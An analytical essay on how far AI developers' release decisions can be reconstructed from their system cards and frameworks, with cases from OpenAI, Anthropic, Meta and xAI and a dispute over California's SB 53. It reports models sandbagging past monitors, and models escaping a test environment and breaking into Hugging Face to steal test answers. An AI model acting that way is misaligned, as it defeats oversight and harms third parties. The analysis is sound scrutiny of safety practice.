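A system card can score well on a template like STREAM and still leave a reader unable to explain why the company released the model. Most of the marks are for individual tests, but the decision depends on how the company combined their results. A reader can find out how much of that reasoning is public by trying to reconstruct the decision from the card and the company's framework, and noting where the attempt fails.

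### Six things to write down

Pick one model and one risk, then write down:

- the conclusion, such as "below the threshold"
- the threshold it refers to
- the results the developer cites
- the rule that leads from the results to the conclusion
- the safeguards the developer relies on
- who decided

A reader can mark each item as stated, inferable or missing. An item is stated if the developer wrote it in the card or the framework, and inferable if a reader can work it out from the developer's other publications. It helps to note the reasoning behind inferable items, because someone else might reach a different answer. In Google DeepMind's cyber finding on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, the conclusion is stated but the results are missing.

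OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model released in February. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. The card does not give the pass marks, but a reader can estimate one of them. OpenAI writes that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be High, and it measures consistency with CVE-Bench, on which the old model scored 87 percent and the new one 90. The pass mark was therefore probably between the two. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the models were only about three successful runs apart out of 102. This estimate is a guess, since OpenAI also considered other evidence.

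The last step is to ask which test results would have changed the decision. If none would have, the tests were not the reason for it.

### GPT-5.5 and laboratory design

In April 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, the level for a model that can help novices make known weapons. For cybersecurity, the system card adds "but below Critical" to the High rating. The biology section has no such phrase, so readers have to infer that OpenAI also placed the model below the biological Critical level, which mainly concerns helping experts create new threats.

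The best evidence comes from two laboratory design tests with numerical thresholds. In one, GPT-5.5 had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. It scored 0.4 percent, and OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50 percent. In the other, it designed DNA sequences that had to beat those from a free design program. Its win rate was 13.82 percent, and the threshold was 80 percent. OpenAI had also decided in advance to investigate further if general biochemistry scores rose 30 points over the previous model's, and they rose 1.35 points.

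OpenAI says it chose a figure as high as 50 percent because biological projects have many steps and errors compound. A five-step project succeeds about 3 percent of the time if each step succeeds half the time, and about 59 percent of the time if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time.

The protein score would have had to rise more than a hundredfold to reach the threshold for concern, which makes this look like an easy case, but the score may mostly reflect the test's format, as may Astra's zero on the same test. OpenAI counted a question as solved if one of four attempts succeeded. If a single correct pick earned credit, a model that knew no biology could have passed the threshold by picking one protein at random each time, which would score about 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent.

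OpenAI retired both tests in September. In the card for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, it gives the thresholds it used "in the past" as 30 percent for the protein test and 90 percent for the DNA test, rather than 50 and 80. It probably changed them between the two cards. GPT-5.5 would have been below the new thresholds too, so the conclusion would be the same, but a reader who had only the later card would have the wrong thresholds for the GPT-5.5 decision.

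The rule is incomplete in any case. If GPT-5.5 had scored 60 percent on proteins and 14 percent on DNA, only one result would have been above its threshold, and the April card does not explain whether that would have made the model Critical. It also does not explain which of its seven biological tests are relevant to which level.

It is also unclear how OpenAI weighed the outside evidence. SecureBio's main worry was that the model could help experts, the group the Critical level concerns, with sophisticated planning. The card includes this worry, but OpenAI does not explain why the design tests outweighed it. For safeguards, OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5 card. Readers can infer the decision-maker from the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards.

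### Claude Opus 4.7 and automated research

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 was below its threshold for automating AI research. The company had seen no sustained twofold speed-up in progress, and its responsible officer judged that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic also reported scores on research tasks but did not base its conclusion on them.

This decision is easier to reconstruct than one might expect, given its reliance on judgement. The published record gives the conclusion, the threshold, the decision-maker and a result that would have changed the decision, which was a sustained doubling of the pace. A reader can ignore the task scores, since apparently no score would have changed the conclusion.

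A doubling takes time to show up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a combined capability score normally rises by one point a month. If a new model doubled the pace, the score would be two points higher than expected after two months, which is too small a gap to detect with a margin of error of three points. After a year the gap would be a clear 12 points, but by then the company would have released the model and probably its successor. The test is therefore better at confirming that earlier models had not sped up research than at predicting what a new one will do. The officer has to judge what the test cannot yet show, and that judgement rested partly on staff members' experience of the model, a kind of evidence that METR later criticised in its review of an Anthropic risk report.

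Even if progress clearly doubled in speed, the model might not be the cause, because a company that bought twice as many chips might also progress faster. To apply the rule, a reader would need to know how Anthropic separates the model's contribution from that of additional chips.

### Muse Spark and Grok 4.1

Meta rated Muse Spark's risk in chemistry and biology as high before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Because Meta published both ratings, readers can tell that the release depended on the safeguards. If someone stole the model and removed its refusals, the high rating would apply.

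A reader needs one rule to get from test results to the "high" rating and another to get from evidence about the safeguards to "moderate or lower". Meta defines its levels in words, by how much a model helps with a threat scenario, so a reader can see roughly why strong results would count as high but not what score is enough. The second rule matters more for the release. A determined tester will usually find some way past a safeguard, and the phrase "moderate or lower" doesn't specify how many such failures would have moved the rating back up.

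xAI assigned Grok 4.1 no risk tier. It published scores on dangerous knowledge and compared some of them with other models' scores, but the first item on the list is missing, so there is no conclusion for the results to support. xAI did release the model, and must have found the risk acceptable, but a reader who wants to know why would have to invent an argument on the company's behalf.

The numerical release conditions in xAI's framework limited how often a model lied and how often it answered restricted queries. They didn't limit its knowledge of virology or chemistry, so they don't fill the gap.

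### GPT-6 Astra, five months after GPT-5.5

OpenAI's reporting on biology improved over the summer. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, sorts the tests by level and now bases the decision on how many results exceed their thresholds. Results on three of the four High tests did, so OpenAI treated the models as High. OpenAI counted "2" Critical tests, with neither result above its threshold, so it did not treat the models as Critical. The card's table lists three Critical tests, and the count doesn't show which one was left out.

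In its September card for Astra, OpenAI gives the same kind of count but supports it better, with a threshold and Astra's score for each of the eight tests. Three of the four High scores were again above their thresholds, and none of the four Critical scores was. Astra came closest to a Critical threshold when predicting how well altered versions of a virus shell, of a type used in gene therapy, will package their contents. It scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. Among the tests where higher is better, the gap was widest for predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells. The best Astra version scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

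One of the three High results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra scored 63 percent on the tacit knowledge test, below the threshold of 80, but 90 percent when refusals counted as correct. Without that adjustment, only two of the four tests would be above their thresholds. OpenAI does not give a minimum number of tests, so two might also have been enough. It does say that further laboratory trials with people could change the conclusion.

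For the Critical level, the record still lacks the number of tests on which a model would have to cross the threshold. All four tests concern design, although OpenAI names creative ideation as one of the main obstacles to making a new threat. A model can also reach Critical by running the whole engineering process without a human, which none of the tests requires. Low design scores could still rule out Critical if every route to a new weapon requires good design, but OpenAI would need to make that argument.

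SecureBio's findings on Astra are also less reassuring than the "0 of 4" result. Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that produced designable proteins within the limits of its design task. A version of Astra without trained refusals gave the first answer to receive full credit on a test of evading DNA-order screening, though SecureBio's reviewers were unsure the method would work in practice. OpenAI reports both findings but doesn't say how much weight it gave them.

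A different chapter of the card contains another caveat. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, the company's monitors often missed the underperformance, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behavior reliably. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests. But a decision based on low scores assumes that the model was trying, so a reconstruction should list that assumption next to the scores.

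The table covers the first five items and the final question.

| | GPT-5.5, biology | Claude Opus 4.7, AI research | Muse Spark, chemistry and biology | Grok 4.1 | GPT-6 Astra, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | High: stated. Below Critical: inferable | Below threshold: stated | High before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after: stated | Missing | High, not Critical: stated |
| Threshold | Stated in words | Stated | Stated in words | Missing for dangerous abilities | Stated in words |
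| Results | Stated | Stated, but task scores set aside | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Rule | Missing, though some tests have numbers | Partly stated: no sustained doubling, plus judgement | Inferable only roughly | Missing | Partly stated: a count, with no minimum |
| Safeguards | Stated in an earlier card | Not needed for this conclusion | Stated, and decisive | Stated, but tied to no level of ability | Stated |
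| What would have changed it? | Inferable: perhaps one design score above its number | Stated: a sustained doubling | Inferable: failing safeguards, amount unknown | Inferable only for lying and for answering restricted queries | Partly stated: laboratory trials for High. Inferable for Critical |

Anthropic names a responsible officer in its decision. OpenAI also identifies who decided, writing in the Astra card that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that its leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI does not say there whether anyone disagreed.

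Astra's cyber decision was more consequential, because OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical and released it anyway, two days after announcing the finding. The capability evidence is unusually open and includes results that count against that finding. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI took the cautious choice of giving more weight to its own supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system.

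Once a company has accepted that a model is Critical, the release depends on the safeguards, but again there is no published rule for when they are sufficient. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company believes that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The card does not state what refusal rate would have been too low for release, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back at 80 percent. The card summarizes an internal report, which may contain the answer.

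### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, tried to reconstruct OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.3-Codex and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required, and had therefore broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

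OpenAI and The Midas Project agreed on most of the record. OpenAI had classed a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and had added safeguards against misuse by customers. They disagreed about a second kind of safeguard, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging research while the company uses it internally. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity.

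In the card, OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give that impression. It writes that it meant such safeguards are needed when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

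So OpenAI's defence holds only if the framework means what OpenAI says it means and the model lacks long-range autonomy.

The first question is hard for an outsider to settle. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the text was unambiguous. OpenAI may well have intended its narrower reading from the start, but it published that reading on the day it released the model, when the broader one would have been very inconvenient. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand, and this seems right even if OpenAI's account of its intentions is accurate.

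The second can be checked against the card, where the evidence is mixed:

| Evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy | Evidence that it might have had some |
|---|---|
| It solved none of Irregular's scenarios that test planning over many stages of an attack | OpenAI's own simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" |
| Proxy tests such as TerminalBench, according to OpenAI | The US testing centre CAISI saw it still making new findings after tens of hours of work |
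| The judgement of OpenAI's experts | The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work |

OpenAI also admits in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the gap, since it lists long-range autonomy as a "research category", an area the company was still studying, and cybersecurity as a category it formally tracked. So, on OpenAI's reading, a required safeguard depended on an ability for which the company had not yet set a threshold.

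The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model had no long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out either. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards.

OpenAI did not have the safeguards for internal use ready. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it writes that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on those safeguards. It adds that the monitoring suggested the model had a low tendency to misbehave. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI comes close to admitting in its card that it breached the framework.

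No public ruling seems to have followed. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and a July article by Nolan mentions no penalty. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* still lists the release as a case of evading the rules.

OpenAI's practice changed faster than the framework's text. By September, OpenAI monitored internal use with the ability to alert staff to stop a task, and it required alignment tests before a model's internal release. OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use because of its cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously", which matches OpenAI's February reading of the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was still preparing a new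 version of the framework in August.

### The same argument in July

A second dispute began over evidence that emerged after a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July, put GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical cyber level because in testing it could not autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish. About two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

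Several outsiders concluded that at least one of the models must be Critical. When Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked OpenAI whether it agreed, the company did not answer but said it would publish a technical report after a review. The answer mattered because OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

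Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the threshold, but he noted a way OpenAI could disagree. One version of the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, which give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A second version covers carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. Whether Hugging Face's systems counted as hardened is also a matter of judgement.

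OpenAI seems to have decided that the GPT-5.6 models did not meet its Critical threshold. In August it again described them as High, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical. It may have had good reasons, such as how well defended the systems really were. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, so the classification was not the only thing that could slow it down. But an outsider could not have predicted the classification by carefully applying the published threshold to the published facts.

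Nolan's July article describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, whereas the February one treats it as binding under California law. OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework between the two articles, so anyone bringing a similar complaint now would first have to establish which document the company must legally follow.

### The defence of expert judgement

Companies have a good argument for not deciding releases by formula. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI lists the limits of its three cyber tests. The hacking challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders watching. OpenAI therefore treats success on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Its Frontier Governance Framework draws on outside research, expert advice and experience with released models as well as tests.

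Fixed rules can also err in either direction. A rule that changed a model's category because of three successful runs on CVE-Bench would give far too much weight to noise. A rule that followed Irregular's results on hardened targets would have put Astra below Critical, and OpenAI's experts were probably right to overrule those results. In biology, OpenAI thinks two of the High tests may be close to saturation, so a count of three out of four will mean less with each new model.

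Expert judgement therefore has to be part of the decision. But a company could truthfully write "our experts judged the risk acceptable" after a careful review or after a hurried one whose members knew the launch date. The experts work for the company, and its leadership can accept or reject their advice. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the company relied on judgement where it had no robust test, and that judgement allowed the release.

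Forecasters and doctors also make judgements that nobody can reduce to a formula, but others can check them later because the forecast or diagnosis is on record. A developer could allow similar checks by publishing three facts about each major decision.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to report dissent. A system card can describe a unanimous committee decision and a four-to-three split in the same words, which hides how close the second was. The dissenters' reasons matter more than the vote count, because readers can later check whether the dissenters were right.

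Readers can sometimes work out the maximum time a developer had to review test results. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April and OpenAI published the card the same month, so OpenAI had at most three weeks to consider SecureBio's findings before publishing, and may have had much less. A card could state the number of working days between the last important result and the release decision.

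**Conditions for reversal.** OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it would have investigated and become more cautious if some checks on everyday conversations had shown "more substantial deterioration". Nobody outside the company could tell whether this condition had been met. The condition in the GPT-5.5 card, a 30-point jump, is better because anyone can compare it with the result.

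Conditions should also cover events after release. OpenAI has shown that it can reverse a decision. When a long-running internal model behaved in ways its tests had not caught, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. If OpenAI had published a rule in advance that an unprompted break-in at a real company would move a model to Critical until a review was complete, the argument in July would have ended quickly.

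For the imaginary Orchard 3, all of this would fit in a paragraph:

> We classed Orchard 3 as below our biological threshold but applied that threshold's safeguards anyway, because the test could not rule out that the model had reached it. The seven members of our safety committee had all the results for eight working days. Two disagreed with the classification, because an outside tester's prompts had worked better than ours. The chief executive accepted the majority view. We will reclassify the model if any tester scores 61 or more on our questions, or if novices in a trial ending in June do at least 20 percentage points better with the model than without it.

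A biologist who thinks a 20-point threshold is too high can now say so before the trial ends. If the trial finds a gain of 25 points and the classification stays the same, readers will notice the discrepancy.

The most serious objection is that publishing dissent could discourage it. A member of a safety committee might keep quiet if a disagreement could end up in a lawsuit, and a company might start appointing people who tend to agree. Leaving out names would help with the first problem, though perhaps not much on a committee of seven. The company could also give the full record to a regulator or an outside reviewer and publish only the vote and the main reason on each side.

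Reversal conditions, like any precise promise, also carry a legal risk for the company. A cautious legal department could choose conditions that will never occur, such as a gain of 90 points. Readers would at least be able to see this if the conditions were published, but not if only the people who approved the release knew them.
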